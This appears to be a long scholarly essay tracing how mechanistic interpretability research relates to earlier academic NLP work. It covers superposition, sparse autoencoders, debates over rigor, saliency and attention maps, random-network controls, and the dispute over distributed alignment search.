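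*Toy Models of Superposition* addressed that question. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress and reconstruct artificial features. Since they had made up the features, they could see exactly how a network stored them. One network had to fit five features of differing importance into two dimensions. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. With each feature inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The change from dropping a feature to storing it in superposition was abrupt.

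Elhage and colleagues also found that networks can compute with features in superposition. One way to get the absolute value of a number $x$ is to add $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$, which takes two neurons, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 numbers this way. The researchers trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 numbers. When the numbers were sparse enough, the network represented more of them than it had neurons.

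Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each replicated some of the results, and Elhage and colleagues published these researchers' comments with the paper. The replications make errors in the toy experiments unlikely but provide little evidence about large models. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what would carry over.

Some of the theory has led to further tests. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, small input changes chosen to cause errors, as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues describe a later experiment by Stevinson and colleagues on small classifiers. Once the classifiers had as many dimensions as classes, their directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Shi and colleagues conclude that superposition can cause this vulnerability in controlled settings,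 but that nobody has established how much of it superposition explains in ordinary deep networks. MI researchers still regard interference as a serious obstacle. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call its effects on a model's weights a central issue for explaining the model's circuits in general, not just its behavior on one example.

### New scale and new causal tests

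Faruqui's and Subramanian's teams had one training vector for each word in a vocabulary. An SAE trained on a transformer's activations can have one for every token the model reads, which is how Bricken and colleagues got 8 billion training vectors. They reported that more data made the features sharper and easier to interpret. Their model, a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, was far smaller than BERT, which Yun's team had studied.

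The 512-feature dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while the 4,096-feature dictionary had three. One responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. Bricken and colleagues could not explain the third until they decoded the strings it responded to and found ordinary text. They had not trained the SAE to make this distinction. But the result also makes it harder to say how many features the model has, because the count depends on the size of the dictionary.

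Bricken and colleagues had some evidence that the features weren't just products of the method. They trained a second transformer from a different random starting point and matched each feature with its closest counterpart in the second model. The activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for matched neurons.

Their SAEs also let researchers test an interpretation of a feature by looking at how the feature affects the model's output, because training uses only the activations and no information about those effects. For example, the base64 feature for digits makes another digit less likely to come next. This is expected because the model usually receives adjacent digits as a single token, so a token with one digit is rarely followed by another digit.

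Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, who also published an SAE paper in 2023, went further in connecting features with behavior. They used activation patching on the indirect-object task and reported that they could locate the causes of the model's behavior more precisely with SAE features than with earlier ways of dividing up the activations. The older work on sparse word vectors mostly tested whether people could interpret the dimensions and whether the vectors were useful for other tasks. Yun's paper was mainly about visualizing what BERT's activations contain.

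Causal tests of dictionary features were a real addition, though academic NLP researchers had asked for causal tests before. Saphra and Wiegreffe compare recent calls to validate sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by intervention with earlier efforts to validate probes, including Giulianelli's 2018 study. They also note that SAEs assume features are linear and sparse. If a model represents something another way, an SAE may miss it or break it into misleading pieces.

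### Superposition and entanglement

Casper traced "entanglement" in deep learning to a 2012 review by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who wanted networks to separate the factors that explain their data. Many researchers have since tried to train image generators in which each dimension controls one factor, such as lighting or rotation. Casper wrote that "entanglement" was the more standard term when the circuits researchers introduced their own. He thought the new vocabulary might have isolated groups working on the same problem from one another.

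His charge is stronger for polysemantic neurons than for superposition. If a network's dimensions mix several factors, its neurons will respond to several things, so "entangled" and "polysemantic" describe much the same situation. Superposition is one possible cause of that situation. Shi and colleagues show the difference with two features that each have their own neuron. Rotating both feature directions by 45° makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back separates the features completely. The rotated representation is entangled but not in superposition. With three features in two dimensions, no rotation can give each feature its own neuron.

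Bricken and colleagues found another way that neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and each input has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D. Each feature determines a different next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly after A and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training would therefore favor a polysemantic neuron. This persuaded them to stop trying to build language models whose neurons each had one meaning.

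The distinction affects what researchers should do. They need only find better axes in the same space if a representation is merely rotated, but if it is in superposition, they need to find more directions than the space has dimensions, which is why SAEs have such large dictionaries. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition may be a major reason why disentangling representations is hard, which implies that the two terms have different meanings.

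Arora's work is a closer precedent for superposition than the literature on entanglement is. It described more directions than dimensions, used sparsity to recover them, and used the word "superposition". Since the idea already had that name, MI researchers can hardly have renamed it, though they may have failed to credit it.

### What the MI papers owed and what they cited

*Zoom In* has the weakest claim to novelty on this subject under the three tests for rediscovery. Its account of the car detector was new, but anyone familiar with the entanglement literature would have expected neurons that mix unrelated things. Casper reported that the article mentioned this literature only once and cited none of it, although he thought its authors knew about it.

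*Toy Models of Superposition* discussed related work much more thoroughly, as Casper conceded. Elhage and colleagues wrote that superposition "isn't a novel idea" and devoted sections to disentanglement, compressed sensing and theories of neural coding. Their experiments don't repeat what the older papers did. Someone who knew Arora's work could have predicted that a network might store more features than dimensions, but not the abrupt changes, the pentagons or the computation with shared neurons.

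The paper's coverage of NLP was thinner. The preprint's 57 references include Thorpe, Bengio and Olshausen, and two NLP papers on word vectors, but not Arora, Faruqui, SPINE or Yun. Arora's absence matters most, because Elhage and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier work that had unambiguously demonstrated feature superposition in neural networks. The paper itself names word vectors as a place where superposition can occur, which weakens the argument that they are too simple to count. The online version appears to have fixed the omission. A reader's *Notes from the original paper* put Arora first in a list of earlier work on superposition, and the sentence on previous research in a web copy of *Toy Models of Superposition* differs from the one in the preprint.

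Casper more sharply criticized another 2022 paper, on softmax linear units, by an overlapping team at Anthropic. The technique made neurons in a layer compete with one another so that each would have a clearer meaning. Casper pointed out that this was an old idea, and that AlexNet, a famous image classifier from 2012, had used a form of it. He thought the paper engaged very little with this history and made the technique look more novel than it was.

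*Towards Monosemanticity* is nearly the reverse of *Zoom In*. Its basic operation closely matches earlier work. Yun's team had already broken a transformer's activations into sparse combinations of learned directions, and SPINE had used an autoencoder to do much the same for word vectors. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged this, describing the decomposition as "not new", calling the problem mathematically identical to dictionary learning, and crediting a "significant amount of prior work" that had applied such methods to neural networks. A reader of that work would have expected many of the features to be interpretable, but would have found it harder to predict the splitting of features as the dictionary grows and the close match between two separately trained models.

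Cunningham's team and Bricken's used the same basic method and published within weeks of each other. This is close to what Merton called a multiple, a discovery made independently by more than one group, although both teams were building on *Toy Models of Superposition*, which had proposed sparse coding as a way to find the features. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged the Cunningham team's work in their introduction.

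## The charge that academic interpretability lacked rigor

MI researchers' complaint that academic work lacked rigor is harder to check than the complaint about missing citations. They have seldom made it in print, and have rarely named a paper or a flaw when they did. "Rigor" can also mean several things, and a study can be rigorous in one sense but not in another.

### What rigor requires

People want a rigorous explanation to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes. A researcher can test this by checking whether the output changes when they alter what the explanation treats as important, and stays the same when they alter what it treats as irrelevant. Wang and colleagues tested the supposedly irrelevant parts of GPT-2 small by setting every attention head outside their circuit to its average activation.

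Rigor also requires controls. A control applies the same procedure to a case where it should find nothing, as Hewitt and Liang did by giving words random labels. If the result there is similar, the result on the real case needs another explanation. Controls do not guarantee faithfulness. Hewitt and Liang had a control but never checked whether ELMo used the information their probes found.

Claims should also be falsifiable, so that some possible result would count against them. "This head is important for grammar" rules out very little, whereas "without this head, the model will pick the wrong verb form after a plural subject" can turn out to be false. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes how hard it can be to pass a test that could prove a claim false. It reports on three models whose decisions changed when the prompt contained a certain cue. The researchers could locate structure related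 to the cue inside the models and recover it from the activations. They offered three kinds of evidence that the models were sensitive to the cue itself, but each failed the control designed for it. The paper also warns that a control can be unfair without anyone noticing, because an edit made at the same place with the same operation may still differ in size from the edit it is supposed to match, and size alone can change the output.

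Finally, the evidence should be of the same kind as the claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims with Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions. Their running example is a model that refuses some requests. Write $h$ for an activation vector and $y$ for whether the model refuses. An observational claim says that knowing $h$ helps to predict refusal:

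$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$$

An interventional claim says that setting $h$ to some value $\tilde{h}$ changes how often the model refuses:

$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h})) \neq p(y)$$

A counterfactual claim is about a single case, for example that the model complied with a particular prompt but would have refused it if the activation had been $\tilde{h}$.

An accurate probe supports only the observational claim. Earlier layers might represent some other concept that affects both $h$ and the refusal, in which case changing $h$ would not affect the refusal. A researcher who concludes from the probe that people can control refusal through $h$ is treating decodability as evidence of control. Joshi and colleagues point to cases where a linear probe was very accurate but steering the model along the same direction didn't reliably change its behavior.

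They also say that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without extra supervision. That seems too strong when the claim is about a specified change to a specified prompt, since anyone with access to the network can alter one activation and rerun it. The objection is more convincing against the claim that a component is *the* mechanism behind a behavior, because verifying that also requires ruling out other components that would do just as well.

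### What MI researchers have said

The best-known statement of the charge is in Neel Nanda's 2022 guide, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, under the heading "The Broader Interpretability Field". Nanda wrote that mechanistic interpretability (MI) "mostly feels distinct to me" because of its culture, research taste and "the kinds of evidence people most care about". Saphra and Wiegreffe paraphrase the last of these as "epistemics", a word Nanda did not use there. He began by warning that he was biased and knew MI much better than the rest of interpretability, and he called his comparison an attempt to "articulate these vibes".

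The section is milder than its reputation. Nanda treated saliency maps as a black-box method, concerned more with explaining a model's behavior than with exploring its internals. He said that research on activations and weights had much more in common with MI, and that MI was arguably part of it. He thought MI researchers differed in more often studying one model on one task in great detail, but he called this "a fuzzy description and far from universal". He mentioned Bertology without criticism and recommended a review of it.

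His one remark about standards of evidence is a mild criticism of explainable AI, a field that tries to explain models' outputs to users. He wrote that its researchers may care more about whether an explanation is useful than about whether it is faithful to the model's computation. He did not direct this criticism at academic NLP. He also acknowledged that MI's own vocabulary is vague, calling a feature a "fuzzy and non-rigorous idea" and the term "circuit" "fairly fuzzy and poorly defined". This vagueness makes it harder to make falsifiable claims about features and circuits.

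Other MI researchers have mostly praised MI and left the comparison implicit. Nanda said in February 2023 on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that MI achieves "a pretty high level of rigor and reliability and understanding". In his 2024 talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, he described the aim as "a rigorous understanding without tricking ourselves". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that Olah was among the first to try a "truly systematic research program" for understanding networks, and admitted that his experience at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had colored his views. If "systematic" means trying to explain every part of a network, he is probably right, because few NLP researchers had attempted that. But this is a difference in ambition, and a study of one grammatical property can be as rigorous as one of a whole network.

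Bereska and Gavves come closer to a criticism when they describe the turn to model internals as a shift away from "surface-level analysis". The phrase may fit much of explainable AI, but it describes academic NLP poorly, because researchers there were already probing activations by 2016.

The harshest evidence, Casper's report that safety researchers spoke of "traditional interpretability" in a pejorative tone, is secondhand. Casper knew these researchers well, but he gave no names and no example of what they said. He disagreed with their attitude. In *EIS II*, an essay in the same series, he argued that a special concern for mechanistic understanding makes "interpretability" an arbitrary and limiting term. For instance, he considered it a perfectly valid insight that removing 90% of a model's weights reduced its performance by only 2%.

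None of these remarks identifies an NLP paper that failed to meet a particular demand. MI researchers have criticized one academic method, distributed alignment search, in detail. It looks for variables spread over many neurons. The most likely targets of the general charge are saliency maps, which Olah wanted to get away from when he chose the word "mechanistic", and attention maps.

### Saliency maps

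The simplest saliency map for an image classifier uses gradients. If $f_c(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$ on image $x$, the importance of pixel $i$ is

$$\left| \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

This is how strongly the score responds to a tiny change in that pixel. Other methods modify the calculation to get sharper pictures.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps at each stage. A map that explains the network's decision should change a great deal as the network loses its ability to classify. In a separate test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize, and compared their maps with those of networks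 trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and a method called Grad-CAM passed the tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps barely changed when the researchers randomized the network's higher layers. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced pictures strikingly similar to those of some saliency methods. People had found these maps convincing partly because they outlined the object in the image, which an edge detector also does.

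So MI researchers had good reason to distrust some saliency methods, but not all. Even a method that passes the test may be inaccurate, because a map can depend on the model's weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

However, this is not a fair criticism of academic NLP. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that NLP researchers borrowed saliency methods only occasionally. MI researchers also did not discover the problem. Most of Adebayo's co-authors worked at Google Brain, where Olah had also worked, but they belonged to the broader field of machine learning interpretability and published at one of its main conferences.

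The criticism fits everyday use of explainable AI much better. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas et al., 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 71% had used feature attribution, the family that includes saliency maps. Only 29% said they chose a method because it had rigorous research behind it, while 53% mentioned ease of implementation or documentation. Nearly a quarter either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample is small, but it suggests that many people kept using these methods without checking them, years after Adebayo's tests.

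MI researchers have since returned to gradients themselves, as Saphra and Wiegreffe point out. One example is attribution patching. Ordinary activation patching needs a new run of the model for every component a researcher wants to test. Attribution patching estimates the result for all of them at once. If $m$ is the output measure, such as the logit difference, the estimated effect of replacing an activation $a$ with its clean value $a_{\text{clean}}$ is

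$$(a_{\text{clean}} - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

This is a linear approximation and can be badly off when the model responds nonlinearly. But it estimates the result of a specific experiment, which the researcher can then run on the most promising components. Saliency maps often come with no such experiment, so using gradients again doesn't simply bring back the old problem.

### Attention as explanation

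Attention maps are a better test of the charge because NLP researchers did rely on them. Many networks used attention before transformers, and the weights seemed to show which words were important to a network's output.

Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged this in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They trained LSTMs with an attention layer to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such a model computes a vector $h_i$ at each word, gives each word a weight $\alpha_i$, with all the weights adding up to one, and passes the weighted sum to an output layer $g$:

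$$\hat{y} = g\left(\sum_i \alpha_i h_i\right)$$

Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, its gradient and the effect of leaving it out. The correlations were generally weak. They then kept the rest of the trained model fixed and changed the weights. Shuffling them at random often had little effect on the output. For each text, they also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but left the prediction nearly the same, and they could usually find some. If very different weights give nearly the same prediction, it is hard to say that the original weights explain it.

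This may happen because different words can have similar vectors. If two words have the same vector in the formula, a researcher can move all the attention from one to the other without changing the sum. In an LSTM, each word's vector also contains information about the words around it, so several vectors may be nearly interchangeable for the output layer even though the words are quite different.

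Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. (Wiegreffe later co-wrote the history of the two communities, which describes this debate.) They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each text, after training. A real model computes its attention weights from its parameters, so finding strange weights for one text doesn't show that any trained model would use them.

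They proposed several tests of their own:

- They replaced the learned weights with equal ones. On some datasets the model did about as well, so it had no real need for attention there, and those datasets could not settle the question.
- They trained the same model from different random starting points to see how much attention varies normally.
- They trained new models to match the original predictions while using attention as different as possible from the original's.
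- They gave fixed attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. It did better with the original weights than with weights from the models trained to be different, so the original weights contained useful information about the words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one wants from an explanation. Different attention maps can each give a possible account of the same prediction, which is a problem for someone who claims to have found the only explanation but less so for someone who wants a plausible one. In another 2019 paper, Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith erased attention weights, measured the effect on a model's decisions, and found that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance.

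The premises of the rigor charge are more accurate for attention maps than for saliency maps. Attention maps had real weaknesses, and NLP researchers had relied on them. But NLP researchers exposed those weaknesses at their own conferences, two years before the MI group published its first paper on language models. By 2019, they also had causal evidence about attention, because Elena Voita and colleagues had removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from a translation model and found that translation quality hardly fell.

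MI researchers did improve on common practice. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that MI researchers still present attention patterns as maps of which inputs matter, but more often validate the results causally. They also say that many early NLP studies of neurons used interventions to check their findings, but that few of the methods were causal by design. These concessions from members of the NLP group support a modest version of the charge. MI researchers seem to have asked for interventional evidence more consistently, although NLP researchers had been producing it since at least 2018.

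### Untrained networks as a control

Researchers can check almost any interpretability method by running it on a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo's test was a version of this control. In 2018, academic NLP researchers used the same control on probes.

At the first BlackboxNLP workshop, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman presented a study comparing how much LSTMs learn about grammar from different kinds of training. They trained LSTMs on language modeling, translation and two other tasks, then trained classifiers to predict each word's part of speech and a more detailed grammatical label from the LSTMs' activations. For comparison, they did the same with LSTMs whose weights were random. The language models did best. The random networks also did strikingly well, but not when the classifiers had less training data.

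An untrained LSTM has learned no grammar, but its activations still depend on the word it has just processed, so a classifier trained on them can memorize each word's usual tag. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measured this problem a year later. When the classifier is trained on only a few examples, many of the test words are new to it, so it has to use whatever grammar the network has learned.

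Saphra and Wiegreffe cite Zhang and Bowman's study when they say that many probing methods appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. That claim is stronger than the study's main result, since the trained language models beat the random networks on both grammatical tasks. The finding was a warning about probing and did not show that language models had learned no grammar.

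Bricken and colleagues ran this control for SAEs in their 2023 paper. They trained an SAE on a copy of their one-layer transformer with random weights and inspected the features by hand. Many features responded to a single token, such as "file". Others responded to arbitrary-looking selections of contexts such as code, and the researchers found no sensible interpretation for these. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

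Thomas Heap and colleagues took up the question in 2025, in a paper first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They used language models of several sizes and scored the features automatically. A language model described each feature from passages where it was active, and a model then used the description to predict where the feature would be active in new text. More accurate predictions earned higher scores. Features from random transformers scored about as well as features from trained ones.

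The two results are compatible. A feature that responds only to the word "file" is easy to describe and predict, so it can score as highly as a feature for something that took the model a long time to learn. Bricken and colleagues could see the difference by reading the features, but it is not visible in an average score. Heap and colleagues concluded that high scores do not by themselves show that an SAE has found features the model learned and uses, and they recommended that researchers routinely compare their results with those from a random network. Joshi and colleagues cite the paper to make much the same point, and add that the problem is not unique to interpretability. Anyone who tests many hypotheses on high-dimensional data will find some patterns by chance.

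The control exposed a different problem in each case. Guided backpropagation failed as a method because its pictures hardly depended on the part of the network that makes the decision. Zhang and Bowman showed that raw probe accuracy was unreliable, but researchers could fix the comparison by including a random network or using less data. Heap's result undermines a popular way of scoring SAE features, but it doesn't refute the evidence from interventions, such as the experiments in which Cunningham's team patched features on the indirect-object task.

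MI researchers can fairly say that they used the control in their SAE work from the start. But probing researchers had already shown why it matters that untrained networks preserve word identity, and a similar problem affected the automatic scores seven years later.

### The objection that MI repeated old failures

Lee Sharkey, an MI researcher, argued in a 2025 essay that MI already has a paradigm, much of it inherited from computational neuroscience and older research on neural networks. One reader objected that he had left out nearly all explainable AI research from outside the safety community. The reader found this strange because Olah had coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to separate his work from methods with fundamental weaknesses, while MI methods "repeatedly fall prey to the exact same points of failure". The reader considered the failure of sparse dictionary features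 unsurprising, and thought there should have been more discussion of the fact that nobody in the community had pointed it out for so long.

Sharkey partly answered this complaint in his replies to other readers. He said that the boundary around MI was fairly arbitrary, and that many people in the field see MI as part of interpretability or machine learning more generally. He also said that knowing more about computational neuroscience might have saved MI researchers some time, but not a huge amount. If the same is true of explainable AI, neglecting it lost them only a modest amount of time. But the reader's complaint was about specific failures, and Sharkey did not compare any.

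Several of the parallels are accurate. Automatic scores for SAE features were high on random networks, as some probe scores had been. SAE features, like probes, need interventions to show that a model uses them. Circuits also have a problem much like the one Wiegreffe and Pinter identified for attention. Joshi and colleagues point out that finding a circuit sufficient for a behavior does not show that it is the only one, because other circuits may produce the same outputs.

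The reader recommended a 2017 study by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the chip used in early home computers and game consoles. In one experiment, they disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still run each of three video games. Some transistors were essential for only one game. These transistors perform small general operations that the game happens to need, so calling them the transistors for that game would be misleading. The example is uncomfortable for both groups because Jonas and Kording did intervene on the chip, and an intervention can correctly show that a component matters while leaving researchers with a false idea of what it does.

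Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often interpretability papers claim more than their evidence supports. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, published between 2021 and 2026, then placed each claim's evidence and wording on Pearl's causal ladder and compared the two. About 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported. In 76 claims, the wording was one step above the evidence, typically because researchers had patched activations and then wrote about "the circuit" or said that a component "encodes" something. In 23 claims, the wording was counterfactual but the evidence was purely observational.

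Interventions supported 150 of the 186 claims in the study, which suggests that researchers in the field now largely accept that correlation isn't enough. But of the 36 claims that the authors rated as resting on observation, 23, or nearly two thirds, had a two-step gap. Papers on finding circuits, the type of research most closely associated with MI, had the highest average gap rate, at 64%, and applied papers had the lowest, at 35%.

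These figures are rough. Language models did most of the rating, and agreement among seven of them on the size of the gap was only moderate. The figures also depend on how terms are interpreted. Joshi and colleagues treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, though many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can find the information. Excluding gaps that rest solely on such conventional wording lowers the overall rate to 47%. Joshi and colleagues say explicitly that their study doesn't show the papers' findings to be unreliable. They also didn't sort papers by community, so the study can't show which group is more careful.

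Moshkovitz and colleagues examined a larger set, 617 explainability papers from three general machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They also used a language model to read the papers, and its answers matched their own on 22 of 25 test questions. It classified 77% of the papers as proposing a new method and 56% as claiming to test faithfulness, but only 11% as giving any formal definition of their goal. About 19% of the papers concerned MI and 31% concept-based explanations, a category that includes SAEs. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field develops methods before deciding what would count as success. They exempt from this criticism research whose main purpose is to understand deep learning scientifically, which covers a good deal of both MI and academic NLP interpretability.

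MI researchers have made similar criticisms of their own field. Joshi and colleagues credit *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with calling for more rigorous evaluation, and Nanda and Stefan Heimersheim with advising researchers to test whether a component is sufficient and whether it is necessary. MI researchers thus exposed many of the flaws in MI, as NLP researchers had with attention and probes. This makes it harder for either group to treat the other's discarded methods as a sign of low standards.

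Nanda has also changed his view of what MI should try to do. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said his team at Google DeepMind had given up ambitious reverse engineering in favor of tasks on which it can measure success. This makes claims easier to falsify, since researchers can check whether a method helps with the task. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task shows little about the real goal unless it rules out other explanations that would do equally well. They mention that probes trained on SAE features fail when the data changes.

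The pragmatic approach also led Nanda back to an academic method. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice, he said he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called a simple, boring technique that works.

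## The dispute over patching subspaces

Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It is the one academic method that MI researchers have criticized in detail. Later that year, Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that DAS can find a variable in a part of a model that doesn't use it. They published their code, and in January 2024 the Stanford group replied with experiments of its own.

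### How distributed alignment search works

An ordinary interchange intervention replaces a whole activation, such as the output of an attention head. This is too coarse if the model stores a variable along a direction that involves many neurons, each of which also does other things. DAS searches for such a direction.

In the indirect-object task, for example, a few of GPT-2 small's attention heads pass on a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. Since this variable has only two values, a single direction might carry it. A researcher can look for the direction like this:

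1. Choose a location in the model and start with an arbitrary direction there, a vector $v$ of length one.
2. Run the model on two sentences, a base and a source, and save their activations $h_b$ and $h_s$.
3. Run the base sentence again, but give its activation the source's value along $v$ and leave the rest alone:

$$h_b' = h_b + (v^\top h_s - v^\top h_b)\,v$$

4. Compare the output with the hypothesis. If the names come in opposite orders in the two sentences, the model should now prefer the wrong name.
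5. Adjust $v$ by gradient descent to make the predicted output more likely, without changing the model's weights, and repeat with many pairs.

The researcher then tests $v$ on new sentences. The Stanford group usually measures success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchanges after which the model gives the predicted answer. If a variable needs more than one dimension, DAS can learn several perpendicular directions at once, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) added a way to learn how many directions to use.

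In the original paper, Geiger's team found perfect matches for two simple variables: whether two things are equal, and entailment between words. They could also break the entailment representation down into representations of the individual words, so the perfect match was not a complete explanation.

### A toy network

A direction passes this test if its value differs between the two inputs and if changing it changes the output. Makelov and colleagues pointed out that a direction can get these two properties from unrelated sources. They showed this with a network that has one input $x$, three hidden units with the values $(x, 0, x)$, and output weights $(0, 2, 1)$. The output is

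$$0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$$

The first unit, called disconnected, varies with the input but has an output weight of zero. The second, called dormant, has a large output weight but is always zero. Only the third unit carries the input to the output.

Now patch along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, taking the value from a run on another input, $x'$. The two runs differ along $v$ by $(x' - x)/\sqrt{2}$. Multiplying this by $v$ moves each of the first two units by $(x' - x)/2$:

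$$(x,\ 0,\ x) \;\to\; \left(\tfrac{x + x'}{2},\ \tfrac{x' - x}{2},\ x\right)$$

The output becomes $2 \cdot \tfrac{x' - x}{2} + x = x'$. For example, if $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, the hidden units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output changes from 1 to 5.

Patching along $v$ leaves the third unit unchanged and uses the variation in the first unit to switch on the second, which no real input switches on. Patching the third unit gives the same output, so a researcher who looked only at outputs might conclude that the network stores its input along $v$. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

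They expected it to be common in MLP layers. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations have no effect on its output. These dimensions make up the nullspace of the layer's output matrix, and the directions perpendicular to them make up its row space. Information in the residual stream usually leaves traces in the nullspace, even if the layer does nothing with it. The layer can also write in almost any direction, including those that later heads read. DAS can therefore combine a nullspace direction that tracks the information with a row-space direction that affects those heads.

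Researchers can check for this by splitting the learned direction into its nullspace and row-space parts, then patching along the row-space part alone. If the effect mostly disappears, it depended on the nullspace part, which does not affect the layer's output.

### Experiments on GPT-2

For the indirect-object task, Makelov and colleagues chose layer 8 (counting from zero), which lies between the heads that write the position signal and the "name mover" heads that read it. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for that layer's MLP. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on the MLP's neurons and on the residual stream after the layer, then tested both directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording. They measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one. A reduction of 100% removes the model's average preference,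 and a larger reduction reverses it.

| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Row-space part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Part of that direction that the name movers can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

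Patching one direction in the MLP layer removed nearly half of the logit difference, although patching the entire layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of this effect disappeared when the direction's nullspace part was removed. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in a similar check. It also agreed with the known circuit, because only the heads that write the position signal had output along it that depended on the order of the names.

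Makelov and colleagues also repeated the MLP experiment with a randomly initialized MLP in the same place. They trained DAS on its activations and added the change in its output to the real layer's output. The new direction reduced the logit difference even more than the original one had. DAS could therefore find a "position" direction in an untrained layer simply because of where the layer was.

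Their second set of experiments used 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly. For each pair, they used DAS to learn a direction in an MLP layer that, when patched at the subject's last token, would make the model give one subject's answer for the other, such as "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. This very often worked, but patching only the direction's row-space part, or the whole MLP activation, had almost no effect. The conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), reports that the difference between two subjects' activations aligned much more closely with the direction's nullspace part (a cosine similarity of about 0.9) than with its row-space part (about 0.4).

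This result also bears on ROME, which edits a fact by changing the output matrix of one MLP layer. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits by changing activations along a single direction. Without the nullspace part, the change hardly raised the probability of the new fact. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which would explain why Peter Hase and colleagues found that ROME works in such layers. Unlike Meng and colleagues, Makelov's team did not test whether the edits carry over to rephrased prompts.

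### The Stanford group's reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accepted the algebra but rejected the word "illusion". Their main argument has five steps:

1. Makelov's team identify an illusion by comparing a patch along $v$ with a patch along its row-space part.
2. The two patches differ whenever $v$ has a nullspace part and the inputs vary along it.
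3. Nothing forces a network to keep its activations out of the nullspace, so directions that carry a real variable will usually have such a part too.
4. The check can therefore reject correct explanations.
5. So the effect is an ordinary fact about how networks represent things, and interpretability methods should be able to find it.

The first two steps follow from a short calculation. Write $v = v_n + v_r$ for the nullspace and row-space parts, $W$ for the output matrix and $d$ for the difference between the source and base activations. Because $W v_n = 0$, the patch changes the layer's output by

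$$(d^\top v_n)\, W v_r + (d^\top v_r)\, W v_r$$

The second term is the effect of using $v_r$ alone. An "illusion" occurs when the first term accounts for most of the total effect. The third step is plausible, and Makelov's team had themselves argued that activations usually vary in the nullspace.

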